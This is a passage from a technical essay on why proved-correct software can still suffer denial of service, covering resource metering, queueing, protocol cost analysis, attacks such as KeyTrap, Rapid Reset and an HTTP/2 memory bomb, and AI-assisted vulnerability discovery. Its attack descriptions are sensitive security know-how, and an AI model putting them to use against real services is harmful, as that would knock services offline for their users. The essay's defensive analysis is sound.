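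RE# has a "hardened" mode that finds all matches in linear time. On a hostile input of 50,000 characters, this mode took 1.6 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 seconds in normal mode. But it is 3 to 20 times slower on ordinary text, so the developer left it off by default and recommends it for people who accept patterns from untrusted users.

### Steps and seconds

A bound in ticks applies to every machine, but the verifier decides what counts as a tick. Moine and colleagues suggest ticking only on comparisons when analysing a sorting algorithm. If the lookup service does this, comparing two names of a million letters counts the same as comparing two of five letters. A loop with no tick adds nothing to the count, so it could run forever without exceeding the bound. A reader of such a theorem should check that every loop and recursive call contains a tick, and that the work between ticks has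 a limit.

Converting ticks into seconds also requires a bound on how long the code between two ticks can take on the actual processor, which comes from worst-case execution time analysis. If that bound is 500 cycles, a lookup that needs at most 33 ticks takes at most about 17,000 cycles plus a fixed amount at the start, or about 17 microseconds at 1 GHz. The constant factor matters to users as much as the growth rate. For example, the hardened and normal modes of RE# both run in linear time on ordinary text, but one may take 20 times as long as the other.

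### Counting while the program runs

With metering, a system counts the resources a computation uses while it runs and stops it at a set limit, so nobody has to prove a bound in advance. It works on programs that nobody has analysed, including those whose termination nobody could prove.

Ethereum is a network of computers that run small programs for anyone who pays. It has to meter them because every computer that checks the record runs the same programs. Each instruction has a price in units called gas, for example 3 for an addition. The sender of a transaction sets a gas limit and pays for the gas the program uses. If the gas runs out, the network cancels the program's effects but keeps the fee, so an endless loop stops after a known amount of work.

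Gas measures work accurately only if each instruction's price reflects the work it causes. In 2016, attackers slowed the Ethereum network by repeatedly using an instruction that cost 20 gas but made each computer read from its disk. The developers raised the price to 700 gas.

WebAssembly is a portable code format for running untrusted programs in browsers and on servers. The format has no built-in way to meter execution, but some systems that run it add one. Wasmtime can deduct one unit of "fuel" for most instructions and stop the program when the fuel runs out. This is the same idea as the extra argument that makes a function total in Rocq or Lean, except that Wasmtime counts executed instructions. Wasmtime can also interrupt programs after a set time, which slows them less but stops them at a different point on each run.

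Linux lets users load small programs into the kernel through eBPF. Before a program runs, a checker follows its possible paths and rejects the program if the check would require examining more than a million instructions. This catches a plain endless loop, but it does not measure running time. A program can call a kernel function that repeats a piece of code up to 8,388,608 times, and it can nest these calls. Two nested calls of that length would run the inner code about 70 trillion times, which would take almost 20 hours at a nanosecond each.

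### Budgets for processor time in seL4

Gas and fuel count instructions, but seL4 can instead meter time, using kernel objects called scheduling contexts, described in *Scheduling-Context Capabilities* (Lyons, McLeod and colleagues, 2018). Each scheduling context has a budget C and a period T, and a thread that uses it can run for at most C within any interval of length T. Once the budget is used up, the kernel doesn't run the thread again until some of the budget is restored. KeyKOS, a much earlier kernel, had meters that also granted processor time but didn't guarantee when a program would get it.

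*The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2021) gives an example with two threads. An untrusted network driver must respond quickly, so it has the higher priority, but its budget is 2 microseconds in every 3. A critical control loop needs up to 25 milliseconds in every 100. If a flood of packets makes the driver use its whole budget, the control loop still gets a third of the processor and finishes its 25 milliseconds of work in about 75 milliseconds.

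The limit has to apply to every interval of length T, not just to fixed periods. Otherwise, a thread allowed 25 milliseconds in every 100 could save its budget for the end of one period and run straight into the next, taking 50 milliseconds in a row.

Many programs share servers, such as a file system, that work on their behalf. Lyons and Heiser (2016) explain in *It's Time* how this can defeat a scheduler. If the server's time isn't counted against the client that caused it, a client can call the server in a tight loop and prevent another client from getting any service. With scheduling contexts, a client can pass its budget to the server with the request, so the server's work uses up that client's budget.

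If a client's budget runs out in the middle of a request, the server stops, and every other client waiting for it also has to wait until that budget is replenished. Lyons and colleagues let the system's designer install a handler for this event, which can abort the request or lend the server extra time. *seL4 Research Update* (Heiser, 2022) proposes a contract to prevent the problem. A client may enter the server only if it has at least a set amount of budget left, and the server may not use more than that amount.

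Proving the meter correct took years. In 2016 Lyons and Heiser had not re-verified the modified kernel. According to slides from seL4, the change added about 15 per cent more code and several new kinds of kernel object. In 2026 Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, completed the functional-correctness proof of the modified kernel on 64-bit RISC-V processors. seL4 (2026) reported that the proof work uncovered several of the bugs fixed in the July release. The proof for 64-bit Arm was still in progress.

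The proof covers the kernel's accounting, but not yet its timing. Lyons and colleagues put the scheduler's precision at twice the kernel's worst-case execution time. The lowest bound on that time so far is 0.33 milliseconds, which gives a proved precision of about 0.7 milliseconds, too coarse for Heiser's 2-microsecond budget. Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4* describes a project that aims to combine the budgets with proved kernel timings.

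### What a limit refuses

Metering strengthens "the program eventually stops" to "the program stops within L steps" and enforces this limit even on badly written programs. But a computation that needs L + 1 steps also fails, because counting steps does not distinguish it from an endless loop.

Since December 2025, no Ethereum transaction may use more than 16,777,216 gas, however much its sender is willing to pay, so an honest user with a larger job has to split it up. In seL4, frequent interruptions split a thread's unused budget into many small pieces. The kernel tracks only a limited number of them and discards the rest, so the thread can receive less time than its budget allows. Under the proposed contract, an honest client with too little budget left has its call delayed.

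The limit also changes what the correctness theorem can guarantee. Crosby and Wallach found an early meter in djbdns, a program that looks up internet addresses. After following a chain for 100 entries, djbdns stopped and treated the entry as missing from its table. This is safe for djbdns because it can ask another server. If the lookup service did the same, it might answer "absent" for a name it had stored, and the lookup theorem would be false. The service would need a third answer, such as "too busy", and a specification that allows it. An attacker could then fill one chain with 100 colliding names, so that honest users whose names come after them in the chain always get that answer.

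### Choosing between proof and metering

| Method | Cost | Precision | Failure left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof with time credits | Expert work on each program, nothing at run time | Can be exact, but only in the steps the verifier chose to count | A step takes longer than expected, or nobody counted it |
| Automatic analysis | Little work per program | Good when cost depends on sizes; otherwise loose, or no bound at all | As for a credit proof |
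| eBPF's check | A check when the program loads | Rejects some harmless programs | Calls that do far more work than the check counts |
| Gas or fuel | Counting at run time | As good as the price list | Refused honest work, or a cheap instruction that is really slow |
| seL4's budgets | Bookkeeping at run time and one large proof of the kernel | Measured in real time | Honest work that finishes late or not at all |

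A program's author has to supply its credit proof and redo it after many changes, but a meter needs to be proved only once, by its builder, to cover every program that runs on it. Metering is therefore the practical choice for code from strangers, who won't supply proofs. Proof is better when the operator writes the code and must not turn anyone away, because a program proved to stay within its bound never has to be stopped.

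A service can use both a proved bound and a runtime meter. Suppose the lookup service stores its 100,000 names in a red-black tree and has a proof that no lookup takes more than 33 comparisons. Its operator can then set the meter to stop any lookup after 50 comparisons. This will never stop a valid lookup as long as the proof's assumptions hold. If the meter does stop one, an assumption about something such as the compiler, the hardware or the size of the table is wrong, and the other clients are delayed only by the time 50 comparisons take.

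## Overload by valid requests

A proved limit on the work per request does not by itself limit how long a client waits, because the client also waits for the requests ahead of its own, and the length of that queue depends on how many requests other clients send.

### How waiting grows with load

Suppose a verifier has proved that the lookup service needs at most 10 milliseconds of processor time per request. On one processor, the service can then handle at least 100 requests a second. But if 1,000 clients each send a request at the same moment, the last response can take 10 seconds, although no request uses more than 10 milliseconds of processor time.

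Queueing theory predicts the average wait. In its simplest model, one server handles requests in the order they arrive. Requests arrive at random and independently, at an average rate of λ a second. The server completes an average of μ a second while busy, and the time per request follows an exponential distribution, with many short requests and a few long ones.

Let p(n) be the share of time during which n requests are in the system, counting the one in service. Over a long run, the number rises from n to n + 1 as often as it falls back, so λ·p(n) = μ·p(n + 1). Each share is therefore λ/μ times the one before, and the average number of requests in the system works out at λ/(μ − λ). Little's law states that this average equals the arrival rate times the average time a request spends in the system. Dividing by λ gives the mean response time, 1/(μ − λ). For μ = 100:

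| Requests per second | Mean response time |
|---|---|
| 60 | 25 ms |
| 90 | 100 ms |
| 95 | 200 ms |
| 99 | 1 second |
| 100 or more | Grows without limit |

Between 60 and 95 requests a second, the load grows by little more than half while the response time grows eightfold.

In this model some requests take longer than 10 milliseconds, which the theorem about the lookup service rules out. If every request takes exactly 10 milliseconds, the time spent waiting in the queue halves, and the mean response time is 17.5 milliseconds at 60 requests a second and 105 milliseconds at 95. Shorter requests can only lower these figures, so under the proved limit the figures are upper bounds on the mean, as long as arrivals are random.

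If every request takes the full 10 milliseconds and 150 arrive each second, the backlog grows by 50 a second. After a minute 3,000 requests are waiting, so a new request waits 30 seconds.

### Cheap to send, expensive to serve

If a lookup request takes the sender 10 microseconds of processor time and the server 10 milliseconds, one attacking processor can keep 1,000 server processors busy. The ratio of the server's work to the sender's, here 1,000, is called the cost asymmetry.

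*Resource and Timing Aspects of Security Protocols* (Urquiza, Alturki and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Setting up a TLS connection takes about 10 times as much computing on the server as on the client, and either side may ask to repeat part of the process. A client that keeps asking can use up the server's processing capacity.

Requests can also exhaust resources other than processor time, such as worker threads. In the Slowloris attack, a client sends the first part of a web request and then stops. The server assigns the request a worker thread, which typically waits up to 40 seconds for the rest. Just before the time runs out, the client sends another fragment and the wait starts again. According to Urquiza and colleagues, 300 to 400 such requests usually occupy all of a server's workers.

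By Little's law, if each fragment holds a worker for 40 seconds, an attacker can keep 400 workers busy by sending only 400/40 = 10 fragments a second. An administrator watching traffic volume will see nothing unusual at that rate. If each request held its worker for 10 milliseconds, the same workers could serve 40,000 requests a second.

### Meadows's cost-based framework

In 2001 Catherine Meadows published a method for checking whether a protocol allows this kind of imbalance. *Formal Modelling and Automatic Detection of Resource Exhaustion Attacks* (Groza and Minea, 2011) calls it the first and best-known approach to formalising denial of service.

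The analyst assigns a cost to every step that an honest participant performs and to every action available to the attacker. The analyst also chooses a tolerance relation, which lists the acceptable pairs of costs. For instance, it may allow the server to spend "high" only if the attacker has already spent at least "high". At each step of the protocol, the check compares what the server has spent so far with the least an attacker can have spent to get the server to that step. The protocol passes if every pair is in the tolerance relation.

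Suppose a version of the lookup service accepts only signed requests and starts by verifying each signature, which takes a lot of computation. An attacker can send random bytes in place of a signature with almost no effort. This pair, high effort for the server and almost none for the attacker, fails the check at the first step, even though the server correctly rejects every forged request. If the server first required something that takes effort to produce but little effort to check, the pair could pass.

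Analysts applied the framework by hand for a decade before Groza and Minea turned it into rules for model checkers. They used four cost levels (0, low, high and expensive) and defined the sum of two costs as the larger of the two. The model checker reports an attack if the attacker starts a session and the victim's accumulated cost exceeds the attacker's at some point.

Resource exhaustion attacks can involve excessive use, where the attacker follows the protocol like any other client, or malicious use, where the attacker also tampers with messages. In the Station-to-Station protocol, which lets two parties agree on a secret key, one model checker found a known attack in which an intruder passes messages between two honest parties. Both perform expensive operations for a session that is useless to them, and one completes the protocol without noticing anything wrong. Another tool found a different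 attack, in which the intruder avoids computing a new value by replaying one that an honest party computed earlier.

Defining the sum of two costs as the larger one makes the search simple, but it means that ten thousand cheap steps cost no more than one. The tool can therefore find an exchange in which one side spends far more than the other, but not a flood of balanced exchanges. If the client's and server's costs are both "expensive", the protocol passes, although an attacker with a million machines could overwhelm the server. The method also accepts numerical costs if the model checker can handle them.

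### Attackers with a budget

Protocol proofs usually assume the Dolev-Yao attacker, who controls the whole network and can read, block, alter and send any message. This attacker suits proofs of secrecy but is useless for proofs of availability, because anyone who can block every message can deny any service.

Urquiza and colleagues replace it with an attacker limited to a fixed amount of resources in any time window of a given length. They also specify the service's resources, how much each protocol step uses, how long each step takes and when the service times out. They then ask whether an attacker within this limit can bring the service to a state that counts as denial of service, and for how long.

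They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every protocol. It becomes decidable for "balanced" systems, in which every step replaces some facts about the state with the same number of new facts. This keeps the description of the state from growing, which limits the attacker's memory and the number of simultaneous sessions, but not the total number of sessions over time. For balanced systems the problem is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can always solve it using memory polynomial in the size of the problem, but no known algorithm is fast in every case.

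In practice the search can still be quick. In an earlier version of the work, *Resource-Bounded Intruders in Denial of Service Attacks*, Urquiza, AlTurki and colleagues report that their tool finds known vulnerabilities within seconds. One affects network switches that store at most about 5,000 routing rules. An attacker can fill that memory and keep it full with fewer than 4 packets a second.

If a search of such a model finds no attack, no attacker within the budget can deny the service. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who rents more machines than the budget allows. The model also has to include the resource use that matters. If the analyst records "validate the response" as a single step that takes a fixed amount of work, the search can't find an attack that makes validation take a million times as long.

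### KeyTrap

DNS translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, and programs called resolvers look up these names for users. DNSSEC adds digital signatures to DNS so that a resolver can check that an answer is genuine. In *The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail*, Heftrig, Schulmann and colleagues (2024) found that one reply could stop a resolver for hours because the resolver followed the DNSSEC standard.

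A domain may have several keys, and each signature carries a 16-bit number, the key tag, that indicates which key to use. Two keys can have the same tag, so the standard requires a resolver to try every key with the matching tag until one works, and recommends trying every signature as well. The designers wanted to protect availability, so that a domain would remain reachable while replacing its keys or after misconfiguring one of them.

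For their attack, Heftrig and colleagues set up a domain with 582 keys that all had the same tag, and a record with 340 invalid signatures. A resolver that looks up this record tries every signature with every key, which takes 582 × 340 = 197,880 checks, and then reports failure. An attacker can trigger the lookup with, for example, an image link in an e-mail. Invalid signatures take no effort to make. Finding a key with a given tag takes about 65,000 attempts, but the attacker has to find the keys only once.

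They tested the attack on the main resolver programs, each running on one processor core:

| Resolver | Time without answering anyone, after one request |
|---|---|
| PowerDNS | 170 seconds |
| Akamai CacheServe | 186 seconds |
| Unbound | 1,014 seconds |
| BIND 9 | 58,632 seconds (over 16 hours) |

Unbound executed about 2 million times as many instructions as for an ordinary signed lookup. It took nearly six times as long as PowerDNS because, after a failure, it fetches the data again up to five times and repeats every check. With these retries turned off, it stalled for 176 seconds. BIND 9 was slowest because it searched its list of keys from the beginning each time it needed the next one. Running several threads helped only until the attacker sent enough requests to occupy all of them.

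The requirement to try all the keys dates from 1999, and BIND has had vulnerable code since 2000. Engineers had worried about shared key tags before, but nobody had found a practical attack.

Suppose a team had proved a resolver correct against this specification: "accept a record exactly when some matching key validates one of its signatures". No known shortcut avoids testing the pairs one by one, so a program that satisfies the specification does 197,880 checks on the hostile reply. Proving that a program meets a standard that requires this much work also proves that the program does the work, but an ordinary correctness theorem doesn't include the number of checks. A proof with time credits would have needed one credit for each pair of key and signature, so whoever wrote it would have had to state the largest possible number of pairs, which Heftrig and colleagues put at 305,691 for the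 most effective type of key.

Resolver developers responded by limiting the number of failed checks. A resolver with such a limit no longer satisfies the specification, because it rejects a genuine record if the only valid pair comes after the limit. Before the resolver can be proved correct, the specification has to change to define how much disorder in an honest domain's keys the resolver should tolerate.

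Limiting signature checks isn't enough either. The same reply format allows 1,357 keys and 1,357 fingerprints of keys, and a resolver that compares every key with every fingerprint computes over 1.8 million hashes. Heftrig and colleagues worked with the developers from November 2023 and repeatedly found weaknesses in proposed patches. With the final patches, heavy attack traffic still loads the processor, but the resolvers no longer lose other users' packets. The researchers conclude that developers can mitigate the flaw but can't remove it without rethinking the design.

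### Cancelled requests in HTTP/2

HTTP/2, a protocol that web browsers use to fetch pages, lets a client send many requests over one connection, each in its own "stream". To avoid overload, a server limits how many streams may be open at once, often to about 100. The client can cancel a stream at any time, and under the standard a cancelled stream immediately stops counting towards the limit.

In 2023 attackers used this rule in an attack called Rapid Reset. They sent a request, cancelled it at once and sent the next, without waiting for replies. The connection hardly ever had more than a few open streams, so it never reached the limit. The server had often read the request and passed it to another machine before the cancellation took effect. That October, Google and other large operators disclosed these floods. They came from fairly small groups of machines but had far more requests per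 second than any the operators had seen before.

The standard didn't have to change, because it already allows a server to close a connection over suspicious activity. Developers made their servers count cancellations and close connections with too many.

MadeYouReset, which researchers at Tel Aviv University disclosed in August 2025, gets round the count of client cancellations. The client sends a valid request and then a control message that breaks a rule of the protocol. Under the standard, the server responds by cancelling the stream. Many servers did so but kept working on the request in the background. The client's count stayed at zero because the server had made the cancellation. The attack could make many of the affected servers stop serving other users, and some ran out of memory. The repairs either count cancellations by both sides or keep counting a request until work on it has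 stopped.

A verifier could have proved for all of these servers that each connection has at most 100 open streams, and this invariant would have held throughout both attacks. The invariant that protects the server is that at most 100 requests per connection have work in progress. The two are the same only if cancelling a stream also stops its work.

### Floods that fill the network connection

A volumetric flood sends more data than the victim's network connection can carry, so the victim's program has little effect on the outcome. If the lookup service has a connection of 1 gigabit a second and attackers send 10, the router at the other end of the connection has to discard about nine packets in ten before they reach the proved program. The router can't distinguish honest clients' packets from the attackers'. If an honest client's exchange needs three packets in a row to arrive, it succeeds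 at the first attempt about once in a thousand times.

The largest publicly disclosed flood peaked at 31.4 terabits (trillion bits) a second in November 2025 and lasted 35 seconds. It came from a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, known as Aisuru or Kimwolf. The Hacker News' *AISURU/Kimwolf Botnet Launches Record-Setting 31.4 Tbps DDoS Attack* (2026) reports that it included over 2 million Android devices, mostly cheap television boxes. The record had been 4.2 terabits a second in October 2024 and 29.7 in October 2025, according to Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet*.

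The 2026 figures include more large attacks but no new record. Cloudflare (2026) counted 935 floods above 1 terabit a second in the first half of the year, 805 of them in the second quarter. In its third-quarter report, Cloudflare (2026) counted 251 and suggested that the drop may reflect police action against four large botnets. TechRadar's *US and friends disrupt world's largest DDoS botnet* describes that operation, by the United States, Canada and Germany, and puts the number of infected devices at over three million. But the operation took place early in the year, and the count rose more than sixfold in the second quarter, so the operation can't be the whole explanation for the drop.

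The largest botnet measured by the security company Qrator Labs grew from 1.33 million to 13.5 million devices in about a year, according to TechRadar's *Hackers can now launch massive 2Tbps attacks*. One flood in early 2026 peaked at over 2 terabits a second, and its sustained phase lasted over 40 minutes.

Most victims face much smaller floods. In the third quarter, 98 per cent of the network floods that Cloudflare stopped were below 1 gigabit a second, and 96 per cent ended within ten minutes. Cloudflare estimates that even 100 megabits a second can overwhelm a server or website.

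Some floods use correct servers as amplifiers. In DNS amplification, the attacker sends small queries to public resolvers with the victim's address as the return address, and the resolvers send their much larger replies to the victim. Each resolver answers a valid query with the right data, so a proof that covers only the resolver's answers would still hold, even though the attack harms a machine the proof doesn't cover. According to Cloudflare, this kind of attack more than tripled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

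### Overload that outlasts its cause

Many floods last minutes or seconds, but the outages they cause can last longer. Cloudflare reports that the after-effects of a short burst, such as repeated transmissions and timeouts in other programs, can take hours or days to clear. In the worst case, the system doesn't recover by itself. Researchers named this a metastable failure in 2021.

Retries are a common cause of overload. Suppose the lookup service can handle 100 requests a second and receives 80 new ones. The queue formula gives a mean response time of 50 milliseconds, so the service looks healthy. A client that gets no answer within one second sends the request again, up to two more times.

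Now the server pauses for ten seconds. All waiting requests time out and clients resend them, so 240 requests soon arrive each second, three attempts for each of the 80 original requests. When the server resumes, it handles the oldest request first, though the client that sent it has already given up. It completes only 100 requests a second, so the queue keeps growing. Every answer arrives too late, so every client uses all three attempts, and the overload continues after the pause with the processor fully busy.

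To recover, the service needs its load, including retries, to fall below 100 requests a second, which means fewer than about 33 new requests a second. The operator would have to turn away more than half of the users for a while, although the service could easily handle all 80 requests a second before the pause. This failure can occur at any load between about 33 and 100 new requests a second.

Metastable failures make liveness theorems less reassuring after an attack. The liveness proof for IronRSL, IronFleet's replicated server, assumes that the machines keep up with their work. After a metastable failure, that assumption can stay false forever because clients' retries keep the machines overloaded. A finite attack can then cause an endless outage without contradicting the theorem.

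A server can avoid part of this problem by not spending time on requests whose senders have probably given up. Heftrig and colleagues observed that PowerDNS drops packets more than two seconds old after a stall. However, an honest client that is still waiting also gets no answer.

### Defences and what each presupposes

| Defence | Presupposes | Formal analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless cookies | The attacker can't receive replies sent to forged addresses | By hand, for a key-exchange protocol |
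| Client puzzles | The attacker hasn't far more computing power than honest clients | Automatic, for the same protocol |
| Authentication before work | Checking is cheap, and attackers have no valid accounts | Comparison of costs in Meadows's framework |
| Rate limits | The server can tell clients apart | Models of traffic monitoring against Slowloris |
| Shedding load | Refusing a request costs much less than serving it | A bound on waiting is provable, but not who gets served |
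| Spare capacity | The operator has more capacity than attackers can gather | A comparison of quantities, with little to prove |

Stateless cookies defend a server against SYN floods, in which an attacker sends many opening packets with forged return addresses. An ordinary server stores a record of each new connection while it waits for the client to confirm, so its table of connections fills with ones that nobody will ever confirm. A server with stateless cookies instead computes a code from the connection's details and a secret key, sends it to the client, and reserves memory only when the client returns it. This works well against forged addresses, but the devices in a botnet have real addresses and can return the code like any browser.

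Just Fast Keying, a protocol for agreeing on encryption keys, uses such a code and was designed to resist denial of service. Groza and Minea report that Ramachandran analysed it by hand with Meadows's framework and judged it resilient if the server handles replayed messages properly. Smith and colleagues later found two weaknesses, one of which involves attackers who share the results of their computations.

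**Client puzzles.** Smith and colleagues proposed adding a puzzle. The server sends a token and a number k, and the client has to find a value that, when hashed together with the token, gives a result beginning with k zeros. The server checks the solution with one hash. If the zeros are binary digits, the client needs about 2^k attempts, so raising k by 1 doubles the client's work and leaves the server's unchanged.

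The model checkers found no attack on the server in this version, but they found one on the client. An attacker can pass the server's puzzle to an honest client, let the client solve it and use the solution. Because the server doesn't sign k, the attacker can also raise it before passing on the puzzle and make the client work much longer. A proof for one side can leave the other open to attack, so the theorem has to name the side it covers.

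Puzzles also lose their value against very large botnets. If three million devices attack the lookup service and its operator wants to limit them to a combined 50 requests a second, each device would have to spend 60,000 seconds, or almost 17 hours, on each puzzle. An honest user with a similar device would have to wait just as long.

Authenticating clients first keeps strangers from triggering operations that need heavy computation, but authentication itself takes computation. Groza and Minea put the computation needed for public-key operations, such as verifying a signature, at about a thousand times that of secret-key ones. The KeyTrap attack targeted the step that checks whether data is genuine. A server can avoid this problem with a quick shared-secret check if it already shares a secret with each client. A public lookup service doesn't, and a service with free registration will also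 give accounts to attackers.

**Rate limits.** A limit on requests per client stops any single client from sending too many, and provides the minimum time between arrivals that response-time analysis requires. Urquiza and colleagues modelled a defence of this type that monitors traffic to detect Slowloris. But three million devices that each send one request a minute produce 50,000 requests a second, 500 times what the lookup service can handle, and no sensible limit would stop any of them. Limits per address also restrict legitimate users who share one, such as office staff.

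A server can shed load by refusing requests when its queue is full. Suppose the lookup service accepts a request only when at most nine others are in the system. If refusals took no time, it would finish every accepted request within 10 × 10 = 100 milliseconds, and a verifier could prove this bound without any assumption about arrivals. But refusals do take time. At 0.1 milliseconds each, refusing 10,000 requests a second would fully occupy the processor.

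A server could satisfy a theorem that each request gets an answer or a refusal, yet still refuse most requests from honest users. Suppose 50 honest and 950 hostile requests arrive each second, and the server accepts 100 of them at random. On average, only five honest requests a second succeed. To do better, the server needs some way to recognise honest requests, but valid requests from a botnet can look just like them.

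**Spare capacity.** Large networks can absorb a flood and filter it. Cloudflare's capacity is 500 terabits a second, about 16 times the record flood, spread over more than 330 cities. This averages only about 1.5 terabits a second per city, so it also matters that hostile traffic enters the network in many places at once. During one Aisuru attack, Cloudflare's data centres in 113 countries shared the filtering.

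Few operators can afford such a network, so most pay a provider for protection. They then have to trust that provider too, as Cloudflare's outage in November 2025 showed.

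## Whether denial of service stays open to AI attackers

Suppose the operator of the lookup service has every kind of proof described so far: right answers, termination, and limits on the time and memory each request can use. A botnet can still stop the service by sending more valid requests than it can handle. This suggests that denial of service will stay open to AI attackers even when verifiers have proved every component correct. The argument has five premises:

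1. A functional-correctness theorem can allow runs that never answer, answer late or abort.
2. AI makes the search for such runs cheap.
3. Even if every request has a proved limit on time and memory, total capacity is finite.
4. An open service must spend work on a request before it can tell whether the sender is hostile.
5. Attackers can add load cheaply.

Only the premise about searching involves AI. The premises about capacity, hostile requests and load would make a public service vulnerable even without language models. The argument combines two threats, flaws that a few crafted requests can trigger and floods that overwhelm a service with sheer volume. Proofs help much more against the flaws.

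### Three flaws that AI found

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used one of its own models to search open-source software for unknown flaws. Each copy of the model ran in a container with a program and its source code, but no internet access. Its instructions amounted to one paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability.

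One of the flaws was in OpenBSD's code for handling TCP, the protocol used by most internet connections. OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security. A machine that receives data over TCP reports which ranges of bytes have arrived, and the sender's kernel keeps a list of the gaps, called holes. With each report, the kernel deletes the holes that have been filled and adds a new one if there is a later gap.

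The kernel never checked where a reported range started. An attacker could choose a start about 2^31 bytes away from the real data, which made a 32-bit subtraction overflow. The start then seemed to lie both before the hole and after the last byte received. The kernel deleted its only hole, then tried to attach a new one to it, wrote through a null pointer and crashed.

The 27-year-old bug let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine over TCP crash it as often as they liked. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

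A proof like seL4's would have excluded the flaw, because seL4's theorem rules out kernel crashes. Even a much weaker proof, that the code never writes through a null pointer, would have been enough.

The same model also tried about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. It caused 595 crashes at the two mildest of five severity levels and took complete control of ten programs. An outsider may not be able to trigger some of those crashes. But an attacker who only wants to stop a service can use crashes that don't allow a takeover, and so has many more flaws to choose from. In one program that runs virtual machines, the model found a flaw that a customer's virtual machine could easily use to bring down the host, but it couldn't turn the flaw into a takeover.

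Other flaws make a program slow without making its output wrong. *ShadowProbe* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks for functions whose running time grows faster than their input. The tool picks out functions with loops, recursion or library calls that may hide a lot of work, and collects the code needed to run each one. A language model then writes code that generates inputs of any requested size meant to slow the function down, and the tool times the function on larger and larger inputs.

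For example, a loop in the editor that ships with Python removes unwanted characters from the front of a string one at a time. Python can't change a string in place, so each removal copies everything that is left. A string of a million such characters requires about 500 billion character copies, which take 50 seconds at 10 billion a second.

The tool found 162 flaws of this type in five large projects, including the standard versions of Python and Java. Xie and colleagues also tested it on 281 functions from Python's email module, 69 of which reviewers had judged to be slow on some inputs. The tool flagged 76 functions, 49 of them correctly. A conventional fuzzer found 5. The language model also found only 5 when it judged the code without timing it, so the tool's results depended on the timing measurements as well as the model.

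Running the model cost about $0.006 per function, or less than $2 for all 281. At that price, testing all 15,000 functions in the standard version of Python would cost about $90. Not all of the flaws are useful to an attacker. One, present since 2013, makes running time grow exponentially, but only for an unusual pattern of class definitions, which strangers can't normally send. The parser for e-mail headers is more exposed, because mailing-list software and web frameworks use it on messages from anyone.

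The third flaw is in how web servers handle HTTP/2, the protocol that Rapid Reset also attacked. According to Calif's *Codex Discovered a Hidden HTTP/2 Bomb*, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, found it by combining two techniques known for a decade. HTTP/2 lets a client store a request header in a table on the server and refer to it later, usually with a single byte. For each reference, the server builds a new copy, which takes about 70 to 4,000 bytes of memory. The client also controls how much of the reply the server may send. If the client allows nothing, the request stays unfinished and the server can't free the memory.

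One client filled 32 gigabytes of memory in about 10 seconds on Envoy, a widely used server for routing web traffic. Each byte the client sent used up to 5,700 bytes of server memory, so the attack needed less than 6 megabytes of traffic. For nginx, another popular server, the ratio was about 70 and the attack took 45 seconds, which a home computer on a 100-megabit connection could still manage.

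Servers already limited the total size of the headers after decompression to defend against older attacks of this kind. That didn't help against the new attack, because its headers are almost empty and the server's own bookkeeping for each one uses the memory. Some servers limited the number of headers instead, but they didn't count the separate pieces when a client split up a cookie, as the standard allows.

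Calif concluded that "the defect is in the spec". The standard's section on memory exhaustion limits only the size of the table. The author had reviewed the compression scheme years earlier and missed the attack. A server proved correct against the standard could still be vulnerable to it, just as a resolver proved correct against the DNSSEC standard could stall on KeyTrap.

| Flaw | Would functional correctness exclude it? | A theorem that would |
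|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD's list of holes | Yes, if the proof covered the network code | The code never writes through a null pointer |
| Python's e-mail header parser | No, because its results are right | A limit on the steps per byte of header |
| HTTP/2 Bomb | No, because the server follows the standard | A limit on the memory one connection can hold at any moment |

Functional correctness therefore does allow runs that deny service, but stronger theorems can rule them out, and the verifier doesn't need to foresee the attack. The HTTP/2 standard limited the size of a table, and developers limited the size of the decompressed headers. Both limits were proxies for memory use. An attempt to prove a bound on memory use itself would have failed because of the bookkeeping for each header, even if nobody had thought of nearly empty headers.

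### Search, repair and proof

These costs support the premise that AI has made it cheap to find bad runs. But if a proof shows that no header of n bytes takes more than 100n steps to parse, even a better model can't find one that does. It can only look for places where the proof's assumptions fail or its coverage ends. In lean-zip, for example, both of the agent's finds lay outside the proofs.

Where there is no proof, much depends on whether defenders can repair flaws before attackers use them. Xie and colleagues' tool found 112 flaws in Python, of which maintainers had confirmed 61 and fixed 38. It found 28 in Java, of which they had confirmed 5 and fixed none. In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues reported that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. This figure covers only about a month of searching and includes reports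 still waiting for human review, so it is weak evidence of how long repairs take.

Writing a fix can be quick. When Calif reported the HTTP/2 flaw in April, nginx's developers released a new limit the next day. Apache's developers wrote a fix on 27 May, the day they heard of the flaw, but it was not yet in a regular release of the server when Calif published. Users of Microsoft's server and Envoy had to wait for fixes, which The Hacker News (2026) reported later. Microsoft's came in its June updates. Calif had found more than 880,000 websites running one of the affected programs with HTTP/2, though many sit behind large networks that are much harder to bring down.

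A public fix also helps attackers, because it points to the flaw. Calif warns that any capable AI model can turn such a fix into a working attack. It found the flaws in Microsoft's server, Envoy and Cloudflare's Pingora by starting from the published fixes. Operators who take weeks to install an update are therefore more exposed than they used to be.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, as happened with fuzzing tools, but they warn that the transition may be "tumultuous". The people who found these flaws reported them, which fits that view. But unlike a proof, even a long search can't show that no flaws remain.

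### What a limit per request buys

Suppose a verifier proves that no connection to a server with 32 gigabytes of memory can use more than 1 megabyte. One client can then no longer fill the memory with a few megabytes of traffic. An attacker needs about 32,000 connections open at once, which takes about 1 per cent of a botnet of three million devices if each device opens one. If the operator limits the server to 20,000 connections, the memory never runs out, but the server refuses new legitimate users once the attacker holds all 20,000.

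Processor time works the same way. With 100,000 colliding names in a hash table, one lookup could take 100,000 comparisons. At the earlier figures of 500 cycles per comparison and a 1 GHz processor, that is 50 milliseconds, so 20 requests a second would occupy the whole processor. The red-black tree has a proved limit of 33 comparisons per lookup, so the attacker would need about 60,000 requests a second, 3,000 times as many.

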